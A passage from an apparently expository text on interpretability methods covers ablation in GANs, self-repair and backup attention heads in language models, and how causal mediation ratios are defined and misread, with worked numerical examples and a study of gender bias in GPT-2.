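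The ACE subtracts the average output after ablation from the average after insertion, so it doesn't show whether the units are sufficient or necessary. In the two-unit example, suppose b is on in half the images and off in the rest, and we intervene on a. If the output is the larger value, it averages 1 after insertion and 0.5 after ablation. If it is the product, it averages 0.5 after insertion and 0 after ablation. The ACE is 0.5 in both cases, although a is sufficient in the first and necessary in the second. Reporting the two averages separately would distinguish the two cases.

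Bau and colleagues wanted sets of 20 channels out of 512. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets, too many to test individually, so they gave each channel a weight α between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation multiplies the channel's value r by 1 − α, and partial insertion replaces r with αk + (1 − α)r. Because the output changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust all 512 together to increase the ACE, with a penalty on large weights. The weights start proportional to each channel's IoU, and the 20 channels with the largest final weights form the set.

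Using both interventions helps this search. In the product example, when both units are on, slightly turning down one weakens the tree. In the other example, when both units are off, slightly turning up one makes a faint tree appear. An objective that used only one intervention could give no useful signal for one of these mechanisms. Gradient descent still may not find the best set of units.

### What ablation could and couldn't erase

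In the conference-room generator, ablating the 20 channels for people, curtains or windows removed most of that object's pixels. Ablating those for tables or chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it. The effect also depended on the kind of scene, since windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, the windows only shrank or became fewer, or the generator produced similar objects, such as paintings, in their place.

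Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs are hard to remove because conference rooms always have them, so the generator may never have learned to draw a conference room without them. But chairs could also remain because of redundancy, if more units draw them than were ablated. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 channels in one layer matched sofas. If a similar number draw chairs, ablating 20 would leave most of them working. Ablating progressively larger sets until the chairs disappear, or until the rest of the room breaks down, would help to decide between the two explanations.

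The researchers looked at the images that most strongly activated each channel and identified 20 channels that seemed to cause visual flaws. Ablating these channels in images where they were highly active lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. The improvement depended on which channels were ablated, since ablating 20 random channels left the distance at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for the random ablation.

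### The door that appears only on buildings

Bau and colleagues also set the same 20 door channels to the same values at single locations in generated pictures of churches. A door often appeared when the location was on a building, and its size, colour and orientation suited the wall. Doors were especially likely to appear where there was a window, and setting the channels at an existing door could enlarge it. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

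So the 20 channels are sufficient to produce a door on a building but not in the sky. Averaging the effect over locations hides this difference. If buildings cover a quarter of the picture, and insertion raises the presence of doors by 0.4 there and by 0 elsewhere, the average effect is 0.1.

To find where the effect of inserting a door is lost, Bau, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each later layer, relative to the usual size of that layer's values. In *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short account of the same work, they report that the small change at the fourth layer grew to a peak at the twelfth, and that it had a larger effect on the final layers near buildings than near trees or sky. They conclude that later layers can cancel a door in an unsuitable place, but leave open how this happens.

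A door might fail to appear in the sky because the generator learned to suppress misplaced doors, or because its later layers only draw a door when the surrounding channels also indicate a wall. In the second case, there is no door to suppress, because the product of "door" and "wall" was never above 0. Bau and colleagues note that setting all 512 channels at a location to their typical values for an object tends to produce that object, which suggests a test. If this also produces a door in the sky, then the door experiment lacked something in the 492 channels it left unchanged. Researchers could then set those channels to their door values in groups until a door appears. Door values surrounded by sky are also an unusual combination, so the later layers may not treat them as they normally treat doors.

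### Compensation in language models

Later layers can also offset the removal of a unit. The first known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. But when they ablated these heads, other heads contributed more, and the model still mostly gave the right answer.

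McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the layer itself had added, even though later layers had also lost an input. A later attention layer often added more than before, and late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the behaviour came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so favours models with spare ones, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained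 without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's own contribution)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but its size varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

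Part of the effect needs no other unit to change. Before the output, these models divide the sum of all contributions by a normalisation factor S, which is proportional to the overall size of that sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the new factor S′ is lower and the division enlarges what is left:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's contribution)

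If the logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the removed head had contributed 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation alone has restored 0.19 of the lost 0.5, or 38 per cent. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

### Redundancy, backup and released opposition

A small loss after ablation can therefore have several causes. Let a = 1 in the clean run, and let b be a later unit. Freezing b at its clean value after removing a helps to separate three cases:

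| Mechanism | Clean output | a removed | a removed, b frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: output is the larger of a and b, with b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup: output is a + b, with b = 1 − a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposition: output is a + b, with b = −0.7a | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |

With redundancy, b was already sufficient and doesn't change when a is removed, so freezing b makes no difference. A backup stays at 0 until a is removed, and freezing keeps it at 0. In the last row, a had added 1 to the output, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.3 because b stops subtracting 0.7. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, 70 per cent of a's contribution has been repaired, although no unit has replaced a.

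Two heads in GPT-2 small are units of the opposing kind. They lower the score of names the model is already predicting, and they lower it less when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair after this removal to these two heads.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, applied the freezing test to the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as backups. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin between the right name and the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their clean outputs then reduced the margin by another 0.57. Freezing would have had no effect if redundancy alone explained the compensation, so part of it came from a change in the backups' outputs.

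To find such backup heads without testing every subset, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set. They rank heads by how much the effect grows. This takes two runs for each of the 141 remaining heads, plus two reference runs. The method scored 0.941 for finding the backups on the kind of ranking score that Liu and Chen used, where guessing gives 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. A backup that is completely inactive in the intact model looks the same there as a head that does nothing, so no measurement of single heads in that model can reliably find it.

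The method requires the researcher to already have the primary set, and it can miss two backups that mask each other. For example, if the output is the largest of a, b and c, removing a still leaves b and c able to compensate for each other, so neither one's effect grows. The evidence from other tasks is much weaker. Across 12 test cases, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.123.

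Compensation seems to depend on what researchers remove, not only on how much they disturb the network. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score for finding the backups fell to 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with artificial changes of the same size at the same place, and also finds that compensation depends on the content of the removed block.

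### A switch or a slope

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that later units follow the same rule before and after an earlier unit is ablated, rather than switching on when it fails, and that many of these later units oppose its effect even before the ablation.

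To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons gradually between their values for the two versions. The position on this scale is the dose λ, which is 1 at the neuron's own value, 0 halfway between the two values and −1 at the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much a later unit contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a line:

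contribution = own + γλ

If own and γ are both −1, the unit contributes −2 in the clean run, −1 when the core's signal is ablated and 0 when it is reversed. Someone who compared only the clean and ablated runs would see a gain of 1 and might call it repair.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which oppose changes in the core, and positive for 16, which pass its signal on. In the median case, a line fitted at three doses predicted a unit's contributions at two other doses to within 9 per cent of the unit's range. A unit that stayed at its resting value until the core's signal fell below some level would not give a straight line.

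The results from GPT-2 small fit this account fairly well. Gong and colleagues call the backup heads dormant, but as a group they contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their response grew as the researchers removed more name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit followed a line with a negative slope. But gradual growth in the group's total response is weak evidence about single heads, because eight heads that each switch on at a different threshold could also produce it.

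The data don't fully support the claim to have found a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues tested true-or-false verdicts at one position in the text, and chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit the doses equally well, and that the response levels off beyond λ = −1. A straight line also doesn't explain why training produces units that oppose one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which reviews the problem of finding a unique circuit, cites a result that may be relevant. When data have a hierarchical structure, gradient descent tends to spread predictive power over several components, so the others can compensate if one is lost.

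### What to put in place of a unit's value

Removing a unit means replacing its value with another, and Li and Janson note that researchers don't agree on which value to use (*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, 2024). The choice changes what the removal tests. In the earlier example, neuron a equals the heart's size and sets its width to 20a pixels. Suppose its values run from 0.5 to 1 with a mean of 0.75, and the present heart has a = 0.5, so it is 10 pixels wide.

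- Zero asks what the output would be if the neuron contributed nothing. The width becomes 0 and the heart vanishes, which could make a size neuron look like one that decides whether to draw a heart at all.
- The mean asks what depends on the neuron's variation between images. The width becomes 15.
- A value from another input asks what depends on the difference between the two inputs. An image of a heart with a = 1 gives a width of 20, while one that differs only in position leaves it at 10.

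Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend the last method, because the choice of input determines which property the test isolates. To study how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can take values from a prompt about the Louvre to find components that respond to the landmark, or from an Italian version to find those that respond to the language. The result holds only for that contrast. The Louvre test would miss components whose values are the same for both landmarks, such as any that register that the answer should be a place.

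Zero can do something quite different from removing information. Suppose one of Ahmad and colleagues' core neurons has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner. Their formula for the dose of a replacement value v is λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the neuron's own. It gives:

| Replacement | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
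|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | 4 |
| Mean of the pair (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |

For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For the false statement, it makes the correct signal four times as strong. A researcher who averaged over both could find almost no effect and conclude that the neuron is unimportant. Zero ablation also affects the normalisation more than mean ablation or substituting values from random text. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation enlarged the remaining contributions on 100 per cent of the tokens they examined after zero ablation, 98.75 per cent after mean ablation and 90.66 per cent after they substituted values from random text.

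Replacing a neuron's value with values from random inputs can also give different results from replacing it with the mean, even though the random values average to the mean. Suppose a later unit outputs the amount by which the neuron exceeds 4, and 0 otherwise. In the clean run, the neuron is at 5 and the unit outputs 1. Replacing 5 with the mean of 4 gives 0, so the effect seems to disappear. Replacing it with values from random statements, half of them true and half false, gives 1 or 0 equally often, so on average half of the effect remains. Results from single replacements can vary so much that McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

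## Direct effects, indirect effects and the mediation ratio

Causal mediation analysis compares a clean run with a perturbed one, and replaces a unit's value in one run with the value it had in the other. Social scientists and epidemiologists developed the method for studies of people, where it needs strong assumptions. Most of those assumptions are unnecessary in a network, but the results can be just as easy to misread.

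### Homework and exam results

*Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a training programme for students. T is 1 for students who take the programme and 0 for those who don't, M is 1 for those who do more than three hours of homework a week, and Y is 1 for those who pass the exam. The programme might help students directly and also by getting them to do more homework. Homework is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome.

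Let M(t) be the homework a student would do if T were t, and let Y(t, m) be the student's result if T were t and homework were m. With E for the average over students, the definitions are:

total effect: TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

For the NDE, students take the programme but do the homework they would have done without it. For the NIE, they don't take the programme but do the homework they would have done with it. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland analysed direct and indirect effects using such counterfactuals in 1992. The general definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first published in 2001.

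The pass rates in the example are:

| | Little homework | More than three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 20% | 30% |
| With the programme | 40% | 80% |

Without the programme, 40 per cent of students do more than three hours of homework, and with it 75 per cent do. The overall pass rate is therefore 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 per cent without the programme and 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80 = 70 per cent with it. The total effect is the difference, 46 percentage points. If students took the programme but did no extra homework, 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56 per cent would pass, which gives an NDE of 32 points. If they did the extra homework without the programme, 27.5 per cent would pass, which gives an NIE of 3.5 points.

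The direct and indirect effects add up to only 35.5 points. The other 10.5 points of the total effect come from an interaction between the programme and homework. Doing more than three hours of homework raises the pass rate by 40 points with the programme but by only 10 without it, a difference of 30. The programme gets an extra 35 per cent of students to do that much homework, so the interaction adds 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 points. In a linear model, which has no such interaction, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total.

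A controlled direct effect holds the mediator at the same value for everyone. In this example, it is 20 points if all students do little homework and 50 if all do more than three hours. Subtracting it from the total effect would give an "indirect effect" of 26 or −4 points, although homework helps students in both groups. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that this subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation when the cause and the mediator interact. Researchers who hold a unit at zero or at its mean in both runs measure a controlled direct effect, so the warning applies to them too.

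### What researchers must assume about people but not networks

Researchers can estimate the total effect by randomly assigning students to the programme. But the NDE includes Y(1, M(0)), the result of a student who takes the programme but does the homework they would have done without it. For a student who takes the programme, researchers can observe M(1) but not M(0). Robins and Greenland pointed out that measuring both would require testing the same people twice. According to Pearl, researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years because they thought the effects had no empirical content.

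Interest returned when Pearl found conditions under which data from different people are enough. The usual conditions are called sequential ignorability, which *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators* (2023) states in two parts:

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⫫ T, given W

Y(t′, m) ⫫ M(t), given T = t and W

The symbol ⫫ means statistical independence, and W stands for characteristics the researchers recorded, such as family income. The first condition is that, among students with the same W, whether they take the programme is unrelated to how they would respond to it. Random assignment ensures this. The second condition is that, among students with the same W and the same T, how much homework they do is unrelated to the results they would get with any given amount. This condition fails if motivated students do more homework and would score higher anyway, and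 the researchers didn't record motivation.

Even randomising both the programme and the homework doesn't guarantee the second condition, which relates a student's homework under one value of T to the same student's result under another. Researchers cannot observe both in any experiment. Pearl also requires that the programme does not affect W. He shows that sequential ignorability is stricter than necessary, because researchers can adjust for one set of characteristics when estimating the effect of the programme on homework and another when estimating the effects of both on results. In some cases, adjusting for everything at once creates a bias that separate adjustments would avoid.

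In a network, we can compute all these quantities. T is the change in the input factor, M is the value of a unit, and Y is a measurement of the output. One image, together with the noise used in the run, takes the place of a student. The clean run gives M(0) and Y(0, M(0)), and the perturbed run gives M(1) and Y(1, M(1)). We then repeat the perturbed run with the unit frozen at M(0) to get Y(1, M(0)), and repeat the clean run with the unit patched to M(1) to get Y(0, M(1)). We don't need to adjust for any characteristics, because we set the unit's value ourselves and compare the image only with itself.

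*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if researchers specify how to carry out the intervention in practice. For example, nobody knows how to give students a programme while keeping their homework exactly as it would have been without the programme. In a neural network, researchers can carry out the intervention by assigning the mediator's value in the code.

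The perturbed input must differ from the original only in the intended factor, and both runs must use the same noise. Even then, the frozen value may form an unusual combination with the values around it. The results apply only to the images and the change that the researcher chose.

*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) describes another kind of effect, the population intervention effect, which compares the population as it is with one in which everyone has a reference value, such as not smoking. People who already have that value contribute nothing to the effect. For the 100 portraits with 42 people in glasses, this would mean removing the glasses from those 42 and leaving the other 58 alone. The average effects over all 100 portraits would be 0.42 times the averages over the 42, but the share passing through a unit would be the same. Comparing glasses with no glasses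 on every portrait would also require adding glasses to the other 58, which could change that share.

### Two ratios that both measure mediation

Researchers often express mediation as a share of the total effect, but they calculate this share in two ways. The mediation ratio is the share that disappears when the mediator is frozen:

mediation ratio = (TE − RE) / TE = 1 − NDE/TE

The remaining effect (RE) is the natural direct effect with respect to the frozen unit. The patching ratio is the share that appears when only the mediator changes:

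patching ratio = NIE / TE

For the training programme, the mediation ratio is 1 − 32/46, or 30.4 per cent, and the patching ratio is 3.5/46, or 7.6 per cent. If the programme stopped encouraging homework, its effect would fall by 14 points. But a cheaper scheme that only encouraged homework would raise the pass rate by 3.5 points. Pearl calls TE − NDE the necessary component, which is how much of the effect is owed to mediation, and the NIE the sufficient component, which is how much of the effect mediation explains.

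The numerator of the mediation ratio is also an indirect effect, measured with the programme in place:

TE − NDE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

Some authors define the natural indirect effect this way so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Pearl objects that this indirect effect no longer describes the same change, from T = 0 to T = 1, as the direct and total effects. Readers therefore have to check which definition of "indirect effect" a paper uses.

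The same ambiguity exists in work on VAEs. Roy and colleagues gave a component its value from the perturbed run, kept the original activations elsewhere, and divided the resulting effect by the total effect. This is a patching ratio if later layers recalculate their values. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, which builds on that framework, instead freezes the component and reports the mediation ratio, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

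Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a unit as the output before an intervention on the unit minus the output after it, with the input held fixed. If the unit's new value comes from the perturbed run, this is the NIE with its sign reversed. But they also allow the new value to be zero or the unit's mean over many inputs, and the result is then no longer an effect of changing the input factor.

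### Two latent dimensions that interact

Suppose that enlarging the heart in the input raises two latent dimensions, z₁ and z₂, from 0 to 1. We measure how many pixels wider the decoded heart is than in the clean run, and find

increase in width = 2z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂

The total effect is 4 pixels. The tests give:

| Run | z₁ | z₂ | Increase in width | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
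| Perturbed, z₁ frozen | 0 | 1 | 1 | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 |
| Perturbed, z₂ frozen | 1 | 0 | 2 | (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 |
| Clean, z₁ patched | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Clean, z₂ patched | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The mediation ratios add up to 1.25 and the patching ratios to 0.75. The sums differ from 1 because the term z₁z₂ contributes 1 pixel, a quarter of the total effect, only when both dimensions have changed. Freezing either dimension removes this pixel, so both mediation ratios include it. Patching one dimension alone doesn't produce it, so it is missing from the patching ratios.

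The mediation ratio also depends on the direction of the change. If we start with the larger heart and shrink it, the total effect is −4 pixels. With z₁ frozen at 1, the width falls by only 2 pixels, so the mediation ratio is 0.5, the same as the patching ratio from the earlier test. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. A researcher who reports a mediation ratio of 0.75 for z₁ therefore has to say that it applies to enlarging the heart.

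When either of two units is enough by itself to produce the effect, as when the output is the larger of their values, both mediation ratios are 0 and both patching ratios are 1. A low mediation ratio is therefore poor evidence that a unit plays no part.

If we need shares that add up to 1, we can average the two ratios for each dimension, which gives 0.625 for z₁ and 0.375 for z₂. This splits the interaction's pixel equally between the two dimensions. The equal split is a convention, because the pixel appears only when both dimensions change, so nothing in the network determines how to divide it.

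### Effects that cancel

In other cases two dimensions work against each other. Suppose that both again go from 0 to 1, but the measured output is

output = z₁ − 0.8z₂

The total effect is 0.2. With z₁ frozen the output changes by −0.8, and with z₂ frozen it changes by 1. The mediation ratios are therefore

(0.2 − (−0.8)) / 0.2 = 5 for z₁, and (0.2 − 1) / 0.2 = −4 for z₂

The mediation ratios, 5 for z₁ and −4 for z₂, add up to 1, as they should in a linear model with two parallel mediators. By itself, z₁ would produce five times the total effect, and z₂ would produce four times the total effect in the opposite direction, so neither ratio is a share in the usual sense.

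If we ignore the signs of the effects, the ratios become (0.2 − 0.8)/0.2 = −3 and (0.2 − 1)/0.2 = −4. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* calculates ratios this way and then clamps them, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Clamping would turn both −3 and −4 into 0, so the two dimensions that produce the whole effect would seem to have no part in it.

The study counts how often ratios fall outside the range from 0 to 1 before clamping, and treats the result as a measure of how strongly layers interact. It states that the ratio always lies within this range in a perfectly linear model. The example contradicts this, since its output is linear and both ratios are outside the range. The count can also miss an interaction. The width example contains one, but its mediation ratios of 0.75 and 0.5 are both within the range.

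The study found no ratios outside the range in any of its models, but this cannot support its conclusion that their encoders behave nearly linearly. The encoders also pass information through their layers in sequence, which by itself fixes the ratio of each whole layer.

Using only the size of a change causes another problem when the outcome has several parts, such as the latent vector whose change the study measures. Suppose a heart moves 3 pixels to the right and 4 pixels down, and a different unit carries each movement. The total distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Freezing the unit for horizontal movement leaves 4 pixels, so its ratio is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2, and the other unit's ratio is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. The ratios add up to only 0.6, even though the units neither interact nor cancel. Squared distances would give 9/25 and 16/25, which add up to 1. Measuring horizontal and vertical position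 separately and keeping the signs is often simpler.

### Cautions about the "proportion mediated"

Ratios also become unstable when the total effect is small. If we change the 0.8 in the example to 0.9, the ratios go from 5 and −4 to 10 and −9. At 1.1 they become −10 and 11, because the total effect is now negative. At exactly 1 the total effect is zero, so the ratios are undefined. Across these cases, the contribution of z₁ stays at 1 and that of z₂ changes only slightly.

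Epidemiologists call the mediated share the "proportion mediated", and they have seen these problems in their own data. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that over a third of them reported it. The review lists three reasons for caution:

- An earlier simulation study found that the proportion is unstable with fewer than 500 participants, but 21 of the reviewed papers calculated it from smaller samples.
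- It can be below 0 or above 1 when effects have opposite signs, and then has no meaningful interpretation.
- It can be large when the effects themselves are too small to matter to patients.

In such cases, the review recommends reporting only the indirect effect with a confidence interval. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, which studies methods that use genetic differences as natural experiments, reports simulations in which the estimated proportion was implausible when the true total effect was zero and varied widely when the total effect was weak. *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, calculates the proportion only when all the effects have the same sign.

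The limit of 500 participants doesn't transfer directly to networks, because we can calculate the effect on each image exactly. But we still average over a sample of images, and the result depends on whether we average before or after dividing. If one image has a total effect of 4 and a remaining effect of 1, and another has 0.1 and 0.3, their mediation ratios are 0.75 and −2, with an average of −0.625. If we average the effects first and then divide, the ratio is (4.1 − 1.3)/4.1 = 0.68. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* had a similar problem with unstable results when it recalculated the percentage mediated on repeated random samples of its data, so it divided the average indirect effect by the average total effect.

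Dividing one average effect by another doesn't help when mediators cancel within the same person or image. *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness on design innovation* found two indirect effects of 0.0929 and −0.0884, and a total effect of 0.3469. The indirect effects are 26.8 and −25.5 per cent of the total but add up to only 1.3 per cent, so someone who tested both mediators as a group would have concluded that neither mattered. A group of latent dimensions can hide opposing effects in the same way. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the total and remaining effects in their original units, with their signs, and by testing dimensions singly as well as together.

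### What the ratio adds to a latent sweep

A sweep uses values that the researcher picks, whereas the mediation ratio uses the change that a real factor produces in the dimension. To see the difference, suppose the horizontal position of the decoded heart is a weighted sum of three latent dimensions, and we move the heart in the input to the right:

| Latent dimension | Shift of the decoded heart when the dimension rises by 1 | Change in the dimension when the heart in the input moves | Contribution to the movement | Mediation ratio |
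|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 10 pixels | 1 | 10 pixels | 0.91 |
| z₂ | 2 pixels | 0.5 | 1 pixel | 0.09 |
| z₃ | 6 pixels | 0 | 0 pixels | 0 |

A sweep shows the values in the second column, so it would rank z₃ above z₂. But moving the heart in the input leaves z₃ unchanged. z₃ may respond to shape and shift the decoded heart only as a side effect. The encoder alone would give the third column, where z₂ responds half as much as z₁ although it contributes a tenth as much to the movement. The ratio combines how much a unit responds in the encoder with how much it changes the decoder's output.

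Causal effect strength also gives one number for each dimension, whereas the mediation ratio gives one for each pair of a factor and a dimension. With five factors, ten dimensions and 100 images, computing the mediation ratio takes 5,600 decodings: 100 clean, 500 perturbed and 5,000 with a dimension frozen. That is fewer than the 7,100 in the earlier sweep example. However, it requires pairs of images that match except in one factor, and such pairs are rare among photographs.

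A ratio near 1 doesn't show that a dimension carries only that factor. Suppose a neuron stores both the horizontal position of a shape (0 to 31) and its size (0 to 5) in a single number:

value = 32 × size + position

A value of 70 then means size 2 and position 6. If later layers get all their information about both factors from this neuron, its mediation ratio is 1 for each. We would have to test several factors to discover that the neuron mediates both.

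The high ratio also doesn't show that the neuron stores a factor in a form that people or simple probes can read. Position accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance in the neuron's value, so a probe that fits a straight line would barely detect it. To recover the position, we would have to divide the value by 32 and take the remainder. Neurons without added noise can use this code, but a VAE's latent dimensions are unlikely to, because their noise would destroy it. If we scaled the values to a standard deviation of 1, one step in position would change them by only 0.018, much less than noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

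### Following a single path

The direct effect with respect to a unit covers every route around that unit, including routes through other units. In the example with two latent dimensions, the direct effect with respect to z₁ was the effect through z₂. The indirect effect can also combine several routes. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives this as a reason why the NIE is not enough for studying discrimination, since it doesn't separate effects that have an acceptable explanation from indirect discrimination. For example, an employer's decisions might depend on gender through applicants' qualifications and also through where they live, and we might want to judge the two routes differently.

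Pearl therefore defines path-specific effects. Instead of fixing a variable everywhere, we choose which of its values each later variable receives. Consider a network with an input factor x that goes from 0 to 1, a neuron a, a later neuron b and an output y:

a = 2x

b = a + x

y = a + 3b

In the clean run all values are 0. In the perturbed run a = 2, b = 3 and y = 11. To isolate the path from x through a and then b to y, we calculate b from the perturbed a and the clean x, which gives 2 + 0 = 2. Then we calculate y from the clean a and this value of b, which gives 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. Neuron a has two values in this calculation, 2 as an input to b and 0 as an input to y. Freezing a or b couldn't produce this result, because both have to change for the path to have any effect.

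| Path | Effect on y |
|---|---|
| x → a → y | 2 |
| x → a → b → y | 6 |
| x → b → y | 3 |

The three effects add up to 11 because the network is linear. Freezing a leaves an effect of 3, so its mediation ratio is 8/11, or 0.73. Freezing b leaves an effect of 2, so its ratio is 9/11, or 0.82. The ratios add up to more than 1 because both include the path that passes through both neurons. A sum above 1 can therefore mean that one unit feeds another, even when the units don't interact. The latent dimensions of an ordinary VAE avoid this double counting because they are all inputs to the decoder and none feeds another.

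Pearl notes that researchers cannot identify the effect of the path through a and b from human data, even when the variables have no hidden common causes. In a network, we can calculate it by evaluating each function with the inputs we choose. The difficulty is the number of paths. A network with ten fully connected layers of only four units each has 4¹⁰ paths from one input to one output, about a million, so researchers must choose which paths to test or find a way to group them.

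## Mediation analysis in language models and image generators

Most researchers studying large models measure how much of an effect passes through each neuron, attention head or layer, instead of testing single paths through the model. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, did this for gender bias in several versions of GPT-2.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

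Their prompts name a profession, as in "The nurse said that". The outcome is the ratio of two probabilities for the next word:

y = p(he) / p(she)

For this prompt, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so y is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and y to 13.1. Vig and colleagues expressed the total effect as a relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1 = 92.6. For professions stereotyped as male, they changed the word to "woman" and inverted the ratio. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, and found an average total effect of 112.3 in GPT-2 small. The average was 0.12 in a network of the same design with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

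Vig and colleagues measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and patching the neuron at that word with its value for "man". The individual effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but patching all of them at once produced the full effect of 112.3. They conclude that the neurons amplify one another's effects.

Much of this gap could come from using a ratio as the outcome. If each neuron multiplies the ratio, their effects compound. For example, 400 neurons that each raise the ratio by 1 per cent have separate effects that add up to 4.0, but together they raise it by 1.01⁴⁰⁰ − 1, or about 52. Differences between prompts widen the gap further. If the separate effects add up to 3 for half the prompts and 5 for the rest, the average is still 4, but the compounded effects average about 83. On a logarithmic scale, the neurons in these examples would not interact.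 Vig and colleagues report that their results also hold under several other measures, so compounding may not explain the whole difference.

The effects were also concentrated in a few neurons. Patching the 4 per cent with the strongest effects was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57 per cent of these neurons lay in the first layer or in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word before the first layer. The model's architecture guarantees part of this result. GPT-2 small has 768 neurons per word in the embedding and in each of its 12 layers, or 9,984 in total. The two prompts differ in one word, so patching that word's 768 embedding neurons has the same effect as replacing the word. Those neurons are 7.7 per cent of the total and must produce the whole effect whatever the model has learned, but the experiment showed that about half as many are enough.

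The wiring doesn't determine which single neurons have the strongest effects. Vig and colleagues also replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter conference version of the study, reports that only about 30 of the 100 neurons with the strongest effects in this test were in the embedding or first layer of GPT-2 small. The rest were spread over most of the later layers.

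The attention-head experiments used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". The intervention replaced "she" with "he". The mediators were the heads' attention weights, which determine how much the last word draws on each earlier word. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in two neighbouring layers near the middle of the model. One of the strongest heads attended to the stereotypical candidate (here the nurse), another to the words after it, and a third to the other candidate.

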